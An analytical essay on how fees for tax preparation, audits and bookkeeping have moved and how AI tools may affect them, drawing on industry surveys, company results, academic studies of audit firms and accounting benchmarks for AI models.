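CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Preparation Fees Still Affordable, Says National Society of Accountants* (2008) gives a fee of $205 for an itemised return with a state return, up from $201 two years earlier. The fee was $246 by January 2013, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *What do you pay for professional tax preparation and filing help?* (2013), and $273 in the January 2017 report. The surveyed fee rose 36% in about eleven years, from $201 to $273, while consumer prices rose 23% and the official index rose 56%. After inflation, the surveyed fee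 rose about 10% and the index 27%.

If the index overstated price growth by the same margin every year since 1987, the real price rose by about 30% rather than 100%, and output per hour more than doubled. The exact figure is unreliable because the survey and the index cover different firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics index for CPA firms' tax work also grew more slowly, doubling between June 1995 and May 2026 while consumer prices rose slightly more. Other consumer data are more consistent with the faster index. Marketplace reported in April 2014 that tax preparation and accounting fees had risen 5.1% when inflation was about 1.5%. Real fees at storefront preparers almost certainly rose, but probably by less than the headline series shows.

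Recent surveys are harder to combine into a single price series. A 2020 poll reported by The Trusted Professional found prices of $302 for an itemised return and $221 for a simple one. The 2025 fee study by the National Association of Tax Professionals (NATP) found an average of $236 for a basic Form 1040, with half of preparers charging between $150 and $328, but it averaged only preparers who charge a minimum fee plus extra for complexity. CPA Trendlines compares the $236 with $162 in 2024 and reports a 46% rise in two years. Most of that rise seems more likely to come from a change in which preparers were averaged. Among the 7% of respondents who bill by the hour, the average rate rose from $179 in 2023 to $182 in 2025 (NATP, 2025).

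The average price per return at the big sellers depends on their mix of products. Intuit (2026) reported $5.3 billion of TurboTax revenue on 39.0 million returns, or about $136 a return, up from roughly $123 the year before. TurboTax Live, the expert-assisted service, accounted for 53% of that revenue. The remaining $2.5 billion comes to $64 a return across all 39 million returns, and somewhat more if Live customers are excluded.

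### The 2026 season

Paid preparation looked much as it had for years. H&R Block's average charge for an assisted return rose 3.8% in the first three months of 2026, slightly faster than producer prices had risen over 2025. Its assisted revenue for the full year rose 6% to $2.56 billion, according to H&R Block's *Form 8-K* (2026). That increase doesn't necessarily reflect growing demand, because the company had bought out some of its franchisees and now counts their returns as its own. Across company-owned and franchised offices, the number of assisted returns was flat through the end of April. According to an H&R Block investor sheet, the whole consumer tax industry has grown about 1% a year for decades.

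Prices started to weaken on the software side. TurboTax handled 2% fewer returns than in 2025, and H&R Block's paid online returns fell 4.2% up to the end of April after it raised the average charge by nearly 4%. Yet self-prepared electronic returns rose by 1.1 million nationally. Customers were leaving the two big brands for cheaper programs, and Intuit said price is now the main reason people leave TurboTax. Intuit also reported that TurboTax's free customers fell from about 8 million to 7 million. Price clearly affects demand for one company's software, even though it barely affects demand for filing a return.

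Intuit is responding by charging less at the start. Estrada (2026), in *Intuit hits a record milestone of $20 billion in revenue*, reports that the company will accept lower revenue per TurboTax customer to win more customers, and that its shares fell about 9% after hours on the new forecasts. Intuit expects TurboTax revenue to grow 2 to 3% in the year to July 2027 and Live revenue to grow by a mid-teens percentage. Together, these forecasts imply that TurboTax revenue outside Live will fall by about a tenth, even though Intuit hopes to sell to more people.

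Intuit may be losing pricing power even on Live, the version of its software that includes a human expert. In the year to July 2025, Live revenue grew 47% and customers grew 24%, so revenue per customer rose by almost a fifth. The next year, revenue grew 37% and customers 38%, so revenue per customer stopped rising. New customers choosing cheaper packages could also explain this, and one year is weak evidence.

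The IRS competed with commercial software in 2024 and 2025 through a free filing service called Direct File, which about 300,000 people used in its second season, but did not offer it in 2026. Free File, which opened on 9 January according to NTD's *Early Tax Refunds Are Showing a 14 Percent Increase, IRS Says* (2026), still gives households below an income limit free use of commercial programs, though Intuit and H&R Block left the scheme years ago. The pressure on software prices in 2026 therefore came from private rivals.

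### AI prepares the return

Some taxpayers now ask a chatbot about their taxes instead of answering tax software's questions. Cutajar (2026), in *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes*, warns that nobody checks the result. Farris (2026), in *AI is creating a new class of tax liability*, describes accountants having to correct false tax advice that clients got from AI before it leads to an audit. Both write for accountants, who stand to gain from such warnings. These taxpayers can't have changed the filing totals much yet, because the IRS counts their returns as self-prepared and that category grew by less than 2%. Correcting AI advice is a new task for preparers, and few clients will expect to pay for the time it takes.

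Intuit plans to rebuild TurboTax so that the user hands over documents, AI drafts the return and acts on it directly, and a human expert takes over with the full file when needed. It also wants AI to help each expert serve more customers. Intuit says AI cannot replace human review, signature and accountability, which TurboTax Live customers pay extra for.

Professionals are getting similar tools. The Professions Cloud's *AI Now Prepares the Return* (2026) compares products from Wolters Kluwer, Thomson Reuters and Black Ore that prepare a return for a person to review, and lists Black Ore's price as $60. Another supplier, Magnetic, says its agent handles nearly all the preparation of a Form 1040, including parts that need judgement about context, and guarantees accuracy on every return (Gaetano, 2026, *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee*). If such guarantees prove reliable,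 a small preparer could buy some of the protection that large chains now give their clients.

*IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that the agency's preliminary guidelines call on firms to check AI output with due diligence and to pass AI-related savings on to clients. It is hard to police whether firms pass on savings when they charge flat fees, as 81% did in the 2020 poll, because the invoice doesn't show how long the work took. Thomson Reuters found that 49% of tax firms increased their profits in 2025, and 52% of its respondents named efficiency as a priority for 2026.

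Suppose competition did force preparers to pass the saving on to clients. At NATP's hourly rate of $182, the $236 basic return is about 1.3 hours of work. If AI did the preparation for $60 a return and left half an hour of review, the cost would fall by 36% to $151, and the hours per return would fall by 61%. Clients would have to buy 2.6 times as many returns to keep preparers as busy as before. The only large group of new buyers is people who now prepare their own returns. If all 65.6 million self-prepared returns moved to professionals, paid returns would rise by 88%, but preparers would still work about 28% fewer hours.

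## Audit: a service that companies must buy

A listed company that thinks its auditor charges too much can only look for another auditor, whereas taxpayers unhappy with a preparer's price can buy software and file their own returns. As Gerakos and Syverson (2013) point out in *Competition in the Audit Market*, no service from outside the industry can legally replace an audit. Cheaper audits would therefore bring in few new buyers. AI's effect on auditors' hours depends mostly on how much checking goes into each audit, and its effect on fees depends on whether clients can get auditors to share the savings.

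### What an audit fee pays for

An audit fee has to cover the time of the people who do the work and the cost of the mistakes they might make:

fee = hours × hourly charge + expected loss

An audit fee includes an hourly charge, which covers pay, overheads and profit, and an expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the auditor misses a serious error, multiplied by what the resulting lawsuits, fines and departing clients would cost. A 1% chance of a $10 million loss adds $100,000 to the fee. Auditors don't list the expected loss on the invoice, so a risky company sees only a higher quote.

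Audit firms rarely disclose their hours. *Evidence of Industry Scale Effects on Audit Hours, Billing Rates, and Pricing* (Dekeyser, Gaeremynck and Willekens) uses one Belgian firm's records of its private-company audits in 2000. The average audit took 163 hours, including ten by a partner, and cost €15,006, or about €92 an hour. Large listed companies pay far more. The median company in the S&P 500, an index of big US companies, paid $7.96 million for its 2024 audit, according to *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*, a survey by FERF, the research arm of an association of finance executives.

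Audit fees grow much more slowly than the companies being audited. Gerakos and Syverson estimate that fees rise 0.3 to 0.4% for every 1% increase in assets, so a company with twice the assets pays only 23 to 32% more. FERF found that companies with $1 billion to $5 billion in revenue pay 0.116% of revenue in audit fees, while larger companies pay 0.057%. Fees grow more slowly than companies partly because auditors test samples, and a sample doesn't have to double when the company doubles in size.

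The size of the sample depends on risk. Auditors work back from the chance they will accept of approving accounts that are wrong, which textbooks write as a product:

audit risk = chance of a serious error × chance that the client's controls miss it × chance that the auditor's tests miss it

Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing an error and, to be safe, assumes that there is one. If the client's controls catch half of all errors, the auditor's tests can miss 10% of the rest. If the controls are useless, the tests can miss only 5%. With a common sampling method, an auditor looking for errors worth 2% of the total needs to test about 115 items in the first case and 150 in the second. A company with poor controls therefore pays for about 30% more testing.

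### One audit a year, but how deep?

The number of audits depends on how many companies need one. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), a software company's review of US filings, counted 6,674 companies reporting audit fees for the 2025 financial year, the fewest in two decades. Their combined audit fees still reached a record $18.7 billion. Lower fees might persuade a few companies to stay listed, or a few private ones to choose to be audited, but no company would buy a second audit of the same accounts.

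Auditors can still do more work on each audit. Suppose an audit takes 2,000 hours at $150 an hour, or $300,000, and leaves an expected loss of $100,000. If 1% more testing would cost $3,000 and cut the expected loss by about 3%, or about $3,000, the auditor has no reason to test more.

AI now doubles the speed of the tests. With the same tests, the audit would take 1,000 hours and cost $250,000, including the expected loss. But another 1% of testing now costs only $1,500 and still cuts the expected loss by $3,000, so the auditor adds tests until the added cost again equals the reduction in expected loss. With about 19% more testing, the audit takes 1,190 hours, the expected loss falls to about $59,000, and the total cost is $238,000.

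Hours fall by 41% instead of 50%, as they would for a service with a price elasticity of 0.25, even though the company still buys one audit a year. Replacing the 3% with another figure changes the elasticity without ever raising it to 1, so in this model the auditor's caution reduces the loss of hours but can't prevent it.

Auditors could also stop sampling and check everything. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that does this for financial documents and sends the doubtful cases to an auditor. It works well when the documents share a layout, and less reliably when they are badly scanned, unusual or in several languages. Checking everything can take the auditor longer than sampling. An auditor who tests 150 invoices at 15 minutes each spends about 38 hours. If AI reads all 10,000 invoices and flags 2% of them, the auditor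 needs 50 hours to check those 200 at the same pace.

Regulators would probably welcome the extra work. They found at least one fault in 35% of the audits they inspected, up from 26% in 2022 but below the 47% of 2014 (Ho, 2026, *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*). Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. If regulators came to expect a check of every transaction, auditors would have to provide it whether or not clients wanted to pay. Deeper audits would also take more of clients' time. In FERF (2024), 57% of companies said they had worked harder to support their 2023 audit than the one before.

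The company pays for this extra depth, but investors and lenders get much of the benefit. Many finance chiefs would presumably prefer a smaller bill.

### Why clients stay

To get a lower fee, a client needs a credible threat to leave. Gerakos and Syverson estimated how readily US listed companies change auditor over a fee, using data for 2008 to 2010. In their model, each company chooses every year among the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and a fifth option representing all other firms. The choice depends on the fee, the company's characteristics, such as size and foreign sales, and which firm audited it the year before.

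They could see only the fee a company paid, so they used the fees of similar companies to predict what the other audit firms would have charged. Expensive auditors may also do better work, which would make clients look less sensitive to fees than they are. To correct for this, the researchers used two changes in the supply of audits that affected fees. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and fees later rose most in the industries where it had audited the most. Mergers between clients lowered fees because they left auditors with spare staff.

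On average, a 1% higher fee made a company 1.5 to 1.7% less likely to choose a given auditor. For the auditor it already had, the figure was only 0.05 to 0.1%. The gap follows from how rarely companies leave. In this kind of model, the elasticity for one auditor is

e = α × (1 − s)

where s is the probability that the company chooses that auditor and α measures its sensitivity to fees, which is about 2 on these estimates. An auditor with one chance in five faces an elasticity of 1.6. About 95% of companies rehire their auditor, so the current one faces an elasticity of 2 × 0.05, or 0.1.

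The same formula gives a rough idea of how many clients AI-equipped rivals could win. If every other firm offered to do the audit for 30% less, about 10% of companies would switch in a year, up from the usual 5%. At half price, about 17% would. Discounts that large go well beyond the data, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

If an auditor raised its fee sharply, the client's board would invite bids from other firms. The elasticity estimate of 0.1 doesn't capture that response because it describes small changes, so it doesn't mean an auditor could raise its fee enormously. Inviting bids can lower the fee even when the client stays. One company told FERF that it had invited bids, kept its auditor and cut the fee by 25 to 30%. Such cuts may be unusual, because FERF's press release, *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value*, attributes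 them to "organizations", while the longer article mentions only "at least one respondent".

Large companies have few audit firms to choose from. In Britain, the Big Four earned 98% of the audit fees paid by the FTSE 350, the country's largest listed companies, in 2024, according to the audit regulator's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (FRC, 2025). Twenty-nine of those companies changed auditor that year, all from one Big Four firm to another. US figures vary with the definition of the market. Gerakos and Syverson put the Big Four's share of listed companies' audit fees at 94% in 2010, while Ideagen puts their share at about 70% throughout the past two decades.

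### Savings from experience

Dekeyser and colleagues had data on both hours and fees, so they could test whether clients benefit when an audit gets quicker. They studied savings from experience, since an office that audits many companies in one industry learns how that industry keeps its accounts and needs less time for each client. Audits in an office's three biggest industries took about 14% fewer hours than comparable audits elsewhere. The fee per hour didn't change significantly, so they concluded that clients on average received the whole saving.

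That conclusion is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. On their other measure, which reflects the number of clients an office has in an industry, the estimated effect on fees was about three-quarters of the effect on hours. The difference could be chance, but with 895 audits they couldn't rule out that the firm kept a quarter of the saving.

Where the audit firm was well ahead of its nearest rival, it clearly kept part of the saving. In those markets, audits in an office's three biggest industries took about 41% fewer hours and cost about 26% less, so a little over 60% of the saving reached the client. Clients that were large for their office and industry got all of it, however strong the auditor's position. Dekeyser and colleagues also looked for signs that the quicker audits were worse, such as clients inflating their profits more, and found none.

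AI differs from experience in two ways. All the big firms are buying it at once, which should help clients get more of the saving. But it also requires heavy spending on software and specialists, which auditors will want to recover.

### Audit firms that hired AI specialists

Most evidence on AI itself is about machine learning that predates generative AI. Auditors used it to spot odd transactions, match invoices to orders and read leases. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, searched more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest US audit firms for AI skills. The share of staff with these skills rose from 0.08% in 2010 to 0.37% in 2019. The researchers then compared firms that had added more of these specialists over three years with firms that had added fewer, adjusting for differences in their clients.

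They report effects per standard deviation, a typical gap between firms in AI hiring. Here that gap is about 0.07 percentage points of staff, or seven more AI specialists in a firm of 10,000 people.

Fedyk and colleagues found that an audit firm one standard deviation ahead in AI investment charged fees that were 0.9% lower after a year, 1.5% lower after two and 2.1% lower after three, though the one-year figure is only weakly significant. The firm had 3.6% fewer accounting staff after three years and 7.1% fewer after four. Junior staff numbers were 11.8% lower after four years, but there was no significant change among managers or partners.

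Clients of these firms also had to restate, or correct, their published accounts less often. Fedyk and colleagues call this a 5% reduction, but it is 5 percentage points, since it comes from a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome. Clients restated only about 14% of accounts to begin with, so the rate fell by roughly a third.

That is a large effect for seven people in 10,000 to have, though it is possible because every audit team can use a tool that a few specialists have built. But firms that hired AI staff early may also have been improving their training or dropping troublesome clients, which could also explain the result. Fedyk and colleagues found that hiring software engineers or data analysts couldn't explain it, but good management is harder to measure.

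Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about jobs. They used 407,000 résumés from 648 offices of 163 audit firms between 2011 and 2019 to find when each office first hired an AI specialist, then compared the change in its number of auditors with the change at offices without a specialist. Offices with AI staff ended up with 4.3% more auditors, mostly at junior and middle levels, and their fees didn't change significantly.

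Audit quality improved on most of the paper's measures. Auditors must warn when a client may not survive the next year. In offices with AI staff, wrong calls on this fell by about a third, mainly because auditors raised fewer false alarms. Serious restatements fell by about 35%, but restatements overall did not. The paper's estimate for restatements that involved the Securities and Exchange Commission implies a fall of 125%, which is impossible, so the exact sizes of these effects deserve little trust.

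### More auditors in one office, fewer in the firm

These two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. "Fewer" in the first study means fewer than the firm would otherwise have had. Law and Shen point out that slower growth is different from shrinkage, and total staff at the firms Fedyk and colleagues studied doubled over the decade. Law and Shen also reran that study's analysis and found that the job losses weakened unless they controlled for both firm size and Big Four membership, which are hard to separate.

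The office comparison has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure the change in total employment. The number of audits hardly responds to fees, so an office that gains clients mostly takes them from other offices. For example, two offices might each have 100 auditors. One hires an AI specialist, wins clients from the other and grows to 102 auditors, while the other shrinks to 98. The comparison shows a gain of about 4%, yet the two offices still employ 200 auditors. If AI had also cut the hours in every audit, they might have ended up with 98 and 94. The measured gain would still be about 4%, but the two offices would employ eight fewer auditors in total.

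Growing offices may also be better able to afford AI staff. Law and Shen addressed this by using the local supply of AI talent to predict which offices would hire them, and their result held. But cities with many AI specialists also tend to have fast-growing companies, which need auditors.

An AI specialist's office may not be where the AI gets used. More than half of the specialists that Fedyk and colleagues found worked in four states and Washington, D.C., and hiring by the local office explained little about audit quality after they accounted for hiring by the whole firm. The audit partners whom Law and Shen interviewed agreed that head office develops the tools, but said that local teams decide whether to use them. It is probably better to measure AI by firm when studying how much auditors have, and by office when studying who uses it, though hiring a specialist is a poor sign that an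 office uses AI.

Partners in both studies said AI had improved their audits. One told Fedyk and colleagues that better quality was the main goal, "and if we are lucky, we are more efficient." Almost every partner in that study said clients expected fees to fall. Law and Shen's interviewees said their fees hadn't fallen because the tools cost a lot, auditing standards still require the same steps, and staff want more pay. Partners have an interest in justifying their fees, but this explanation fits the earlier example, in which an auditor spends part of a saving on more testing.

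### When the client has the AI

Companies that use AI in their own finance departments may save more on their audits. A study by De la Parra, Gallemore, Glaeser and Böke, described by UNC Kenan-Flagler, examined more than 76 million job advertisements placed by about 6,800 listed companies between 2014 and 2023. For each "AI specialist" a company sought, meaning someone with both AI and accounting skills, it advertised about five fewer jobs that needed accounting skills, including about two fewer traditional posts such as auditor or tax specialist.

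Companies that invested more in accounting AI filed their annual reports about five days sooner and spent roughly $425,000 less on audits, with no more restatements than before. Auditors may need fewer hours when records arrive complete and consistent. The dollar figure must mostly describe large companies, since Ideagen's *Smaller reporting company, smaller audit bill* puts the median audit fee at smaller US listed companies at $270,231. Job advertisements also don't measure actual employment, and a company that is cutting costs everywhere might invest in AI, freeze hiring and bargain hard with its auditor at the same time, so AI may not be the cause of the lower audit spending.

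Audit fees also depend on what the client uses AI for. In *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, Park, Wu and colleagues measured AI use from the annual reports that US listed companies filed between 2010 and 2022. They found no consistent change in fees overall, because companies that used AI in their internal processes paid less, while those that built it into their products had more complicated and riskier accounts, so auditors checked them more thoroughly and charged them more. The companies with AI in their products later corrected their accounts more often but had no more material errors, which suggests that auditors were catching more mistakes, not that the accounts had got worse.

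| | Whose AI | How measured | Audit fees | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedyk and colleagues | The audit firm's | Share of AI staff in the firm, 2010–2019 | −0.9% after one year, −2.1% after three | Accounting staff −3.6% after three years, −7.1% after four |
| Law and Shen | The audit office's | First AI specialist in the office, 2011–2019 | No significant change | Auditors +4.3% |
| UNC Kenan-Flagler | The client's finance department | Job advertisements, 2014–2023 | About −$425,000 | About five fewer accounting advertisements per AI specialist |
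| Park and colleagues | The client's whole business | Annual reports, 2010–2022 | No overall change; lower with AI in internal processes | – |

Fees seem to fall more reliably when the client makes the audit easier than when the auditor gets faster. A finance chief who has paid for cleaner records knows about the saving and can ask for a share of it, but only the auditor knows how many hours its own software saved. All four studies compare companies that chose to use AI with companies that didn't, so none can fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of whatever led companies to choose it.

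### Audit fees since generative AI

These studies cover at most the first year of widespread generative AI, and the tools have improved a great deal since. The Irish Times (November 2026), in *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants*, describes KPMG's first AI-based audit of a UK-listed company, a member of the FTSE 250. KPMG said the AI had asked better questions than its own accountants about some of the client's finances and had dug deeper into some issues, though people had to step in. *EY leverages AI for audit* (Cohn, 2026) reports that EY is also using AI to make its audits more thorough. Both firms are describing more thorough audits, and a firm that sells those has less need to offer a discount.

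Published fees show no sign of a discount yet. FERF found that average US audit fees rose 6.4% between 2022 and 2023 and held fairly steady in 2024. The average UK fee for auditing a "public interest entity" (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) rose 7% in 2024 to £1 million, according to the FRC. In the United States, the average total fee a listed company pays its auditor, including for non-audit work, rose 7% in 2025 to $3.36 million, according to Ideagen.

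The rise in the average American audit fee probably overstates the change in what a given company pays. Hood (2026) notes in *Audit* that fees rose while the number of clients fell, and the average goes up when small companies drop out. If 300 companies paying $270,000 each left the list, the average would rise by about 4% without any fee changing. Ideagen also seems to have revised its 2024 figure, which is now $3.14 million but was $3.26 million in the previous edition, *Audit Fee Trends*, for what looks like the same measure. The 2025 figure is only about 3% above that earlier estimate, roughly in line with inflation.

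Clients have noticed that auditors are working faster. In FERF's latest survey, 95 finance and accounting professionals split evenly on whether AI had improved audit quality, and some said it had made the work quicker without giving them more insight. John Minnich, who led the research, said finance chiefs were asking "where are those savings going?" KPMG has asked Grant Thornton, its own auditor, much the same question. A third of respondents were thinking of changing audit firm, but more than half had kept the same one for over ten years, and Gerakos and Syverson's estimates suggest that most will stay with their current firm.

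## Bookkeeping with generative AI

Business owners who don't want to pay a bookkeeper can keep the books themselves or give the job to an employee. A lower fee might persuade some owners who do their own books to pay a bookkeeper, so falling prices could attract more new customers for bookkeeping than for audits or tax returns.

### The monthly close

A small design agency might have a bank account, a company card and an online payment service. At the end of the month, its bookkeeping software imports the transactions from all three, sorts them into categories such as travel and rent, and matches them to the bank statement, pairing a $3,000 deposit with the two invoices it paid. It records accruals, which are costs the agency has run up but not yet been billed for, such as December's electricity. It also updates supporting schedules, for instance by moving another $1,000 of a $12,000 annual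 insurance premium into the month's costs. Then it drafts the financial statements.

The right category for a payment can depend on more than the payee. The same Uber charge may be staff travel on one card and a cost of serving customers on another. General-purpose AI models tend to miss this, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), so accounting products add checks, such as blocking any category that isn't on the client's list of accounts. Many also give each suggestion a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it is to be right, so people can concentrate on doubtful entries. Firms using the accounting agents sold by Ramp, a US finance software company, can let a recurring monthly entry post automatically and have a reconciliation pause for a person to review when the figures disagree.

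People still set the accounting policies, get missing documents from the client, settle discrepancies and review the result. Vendors differ on how much work this leaves for people, and their claims sometimes change from one month to the next. In February 2026 Pilot, a US bookkeeping service, announced an AI accountant that ran the whole process "with zero human intervention" (Pilot, 2026). In June it began selling its system, Meridian, to other accounting firms. *Pilot Says New AI Accounting Platform Meridian Runs Monthly Close* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the company's claim that Meridian completes the close from start to finish, but Pilot also tells those firms that their accountants will review the closed books. *Digits Unveils Agentic Close for Accounting Firms* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a rival product from the software company Digits that books and reconciles transactions as they come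 in, which leaves less to do at the end of the month.

### What Choi and Xie measured

*Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, provides the most detailed evidence on what generative AI does for accountants. It combines a survey, a software company's records and an experiment. The Journal of Accounting Research published it in 2026.

| Evidence | Comparison | Main results for AI users |
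|---|---|---|
| Survey of 277 accountants | Those who used generative AI and those who didn't | 55% more clients supported a week; 21% more billable hours; 8.5% of time moved out of data entry |
| Software records from 79 small and mid-sized firms | Books kept with AI and without it | Monthly close 7.5 days sooner; 12% more accounts in use |
| Pilot experiment | Accountants assigned at random to work with or without AI | Faster and more accurate classification |

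Only the experiment can show by itself that AI caused the difference. The accountants in the survey chose whether to use AI, and busy ones had the most reason to try it, so longer billable hours could be why they adopted AI rather than a result of it. The sample was also unusual because almost all of the accountants were already customers of the software company that worked with the researchers. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, only about a tenth used AI every day, which is fewer than 30 people.

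The 55% figure may also reflect more frequent work for the same clients rather than a larger client base. The survey covered three consecutive working weeks, and CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) notes that the number of unique clients didn't differ significantly. Suppose two accountants each have 20 clients, and one works on ten of them in a typical week while the other works on 15 or 16. The second supports about 55% more clients a week, and those clients benefit from more frequent attention, but neither accountant spends fewer hours per client over the month.

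Accountants' reported time savings also look too small to explain the 55%. Moving 8.5% of the week out of data entry frees about 3.5 hours, and accountants spent much of that time talking to clients and checking work. If they had spent all of it on extra clients, they could have served about 9% more. Adding 21% more billable hours brings the gain to 32% at most. The rest probably reflects differences between people who used AI and those who didn't, or more frequent work for the same clients.

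The software records depend less on accountants' memories, and because firms adopted the software at different times, the researchers could compare early adopters with later ones. Without AI, accountants took about 21.6 days to close the previous month's books. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post on the study, calculates that closing 7.5 days sooner cuts this by 35%, to 14.1 days. But accountants spend much of that time waiting for statements and answers, so the percentage saving in paid hours could be much smaller. The 12% rise in the number of accounts means more detailed books, which help an owner only if the extra categories are right.

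Choi and Xie planned to randomly assign 50 accountants to use AI and 50 to do the same tasks without it. The tasks included classifying transactions and reconciling accounts. The accountants with AI worked faster and made fewer classification mistakes, which is good evidence that AI itself speeds up this part of the job. The experiment can't show whether accountants take on more clients as a result, because the participants worked through set exercises.

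### Why experience helped

Experienced accountants gained more from AI, most likely because they made better use of its confidence scores. According to CFO Dive, they stepped in when a score was low, while less experienced colleagues sometimes accepted low-scoring suggestions or ignored good ones. Stanford GSB reports that junior staff were more likely to accept the output even when the software had marked it as uncertain.

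In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 transactions, the software classifies 50 wrongly and marks 100 as doubtful, including 40 of the errors. An accountant who checks only the doubtful entries, at a minute each, finds those 40 errors in under two hours. One who doesn't trust the scores and checks everything spends nearly 17 hours and finds ten more. One who accepts every entry spends no time checking but leaves all 50 errors in the client's books.

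Experienced accountants also chose their tasks differently, using AI more for classifying transactions and less for accruals, which require judgement about what the business owes. As with the accounting clerks that Autor and Thompson studied, the software took over the simpler work. This suggests that senior reviewers' pay will hold up better than juniors', and that the review part of the fee will be slow to fall.

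### From 55% to a fee

If the study's 55% were caused entirely by AI and meant 55% more clients in the same hours, an accountant would spend 1/1.55 of the old time on each client. Labour per client, which is one part of the price, would therefore fall by 35%.

A bookkeeping fee also pays for rent, sales and software. *Pilot*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, puts gross margins at 25 to 33% for ordinary bookkeepers. Gross margin is the share of the fee left after the cost of delivering the service, so delivery takes 67 to 75% of the fee, nearly all of it for labour. The table applies these shares to a fee of $500 a month, assuming that firms pass on the whole saving and that the AI costs nothing.

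| Illustrative calculation | If each accountant serves 55% more clients | If AI saves only the 8.5% of time spent on data entry |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per client | −35% | −8.5% |
| Fee | −24% to −27% | −6% |
| $500 monthly fee becomes | $367 to $381 | About $470 |

The second column fits the evidence better, but even the larger saving in the first leaves most of the fee in place. With that saving, the price would fall by about a quarter and bookkeepers would need 55% more clients to stay as busy as before, which implies a price elasticity of 1.4 to 1.6. The smaller saving would still require an elasticity of about 1.4 to 1.5. Clients would have to respond this strongly in both cases because the overheads stay in the fee, so the price falls proportionally less than the hours.

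Speeding up routine work alone could also lower bookkeeping fees only so far. The accounting software company FloQast surveyed finance teams and found that those just starting with AI spent 63% of their time on manual work (Salivio, 2026, *FloQast study finds AI leaders close books two days faster*). If bookkeeping firms are similar, manual labour makes up 42 to 47% of their fee, and AI that did all of it for free would cut a $500 fee to about $265 to $290. Teams in the most advanced group still spent 34% of their time on manual work, and closed their books in 6.7 days compared with 8.7.

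Savings from AI have not shown up in the official price index, in which bookkeeping fees at CPA firms were still rising in May 2026. Even if a tenth of accountants used AI heavily and passed on a 25% saving in full, the average fee would fall by only 2.5%, which a year's inflation would hide.

### Keeping the books for a year

Accountants using AI as an assistant can catch its mistakes. An AI agent that replaced them altogether would have to keep a company's books accurate month after month, which is much harder. In 2025, Penrose, a New York research company, tested this ability with a benchmark called AccountingBench. Penrose gave AI models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and compared their work with books kept by a CPA.

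At the end of the first month, the strongest models were usually within 1% of the CPA's balances. Public Accountant reports that later in the year, overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. If the error had grown by one percentage point a month, it would have reached only 12% by December, so it must have grown faster.

Errors build up because each month starts from the previous month's balances. If the agent books a full year's $12,000 insurance premium as a January cost, January's profit is $11,000 too low, every later month's is $1,000 too high, and the balance sheet is wrong until December. A person who noticed in March would reverse the entry. The models sometimes recorded transactions before working out what the source data meant, failed to correct the resulting errors, and eventually stopped trying.

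Models have improved a great deal since 2025. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Mercor working with Ramp, is the largest recent test of month-end work. For the test, 42 accounting experts wrote 160 tasks about ten invented companies, each with about 14 pass-or-fail criteria. The best of nine models in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right in all eight attempts. On 58% of the tasks, no model got everything right in any attempt.

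The models usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. None of 74 failures by the top three models came from misusing a tool. In one, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted money because a programme director had reported on it, although the release required the donor's written permission. In another task, a model saw a zero balance in the account for costs recoverable from clients and concluded that nothing was wrong, but $23,500 of lawyers' fees that belonged there had been recorded as ordinary expenses. Neither mistake was in the arithmetic, so checking the totals would not reveal them.

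These scores understate what AI can do on an ordinary close. Benchek and colleagues kept sets of tasks on which three earlier models had done badly, and left out any task where the right response is to ask the client a question. Developers have also released stronger models since July. But each task covers a single month-end, so the test can't show whether newer models still let errors build up over a year. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) ran agents over a long period in a simulated company whose books they had to close. The agents kept the company going to the end in only 16% of attempts, while the human experts always did. The simulation mostly tested raising and spending money, so it is weak evidence about bookkeeping.

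Tests by companies that sell accounting software give higher scores. DualEntry tried 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, and the best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* reports that the best model in a later round still missed about one task in six. DualEntry has an interest in showing that general models need a product like its own around them. Ramp makes a similar argument, and says its agents beat every general-purpose model in an independent benchmark. When Benchek and colleagues ran eight models in a setup that copied Ramp's but left out its specialised accounting skills, the average score rose by only 1.2 points.

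Accuracy affects price because someone has to check the work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, checking an AI draft takes 15 minutes, and the accountant redoes any failed draft from scratch. If the AI fails one time in six, as in DualEntry's later test, the average task takes 25 minutes, a saving of 58%. Given eight attempts at each of Mercor's harder tasks, no model got more than 21.5% of them fully right even once. At that success rate, the average task takes 62 minutes, so the AI saves no time. In practice, accountants would spend less than an hour repairing a draft based on the right documents, but they would also miss some errors.

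### What AI bookkeeping costs

Pilot's plans start at about $499 a month for an early-stage startup and rise with revenue. At the $170 median hourly rate in the AICPA's survey of CPA firms, that would pay for just under three hours of a firm's time. It would also pay a bookkeeping clerk the median wage for about 20 hours, before benefits. So Pilot is cheaper than a CPA firm at that rate if the monthly close takes the firm more than three hours, but cheaper than a part-time clerk only if the books take more than about 20 hours a month.

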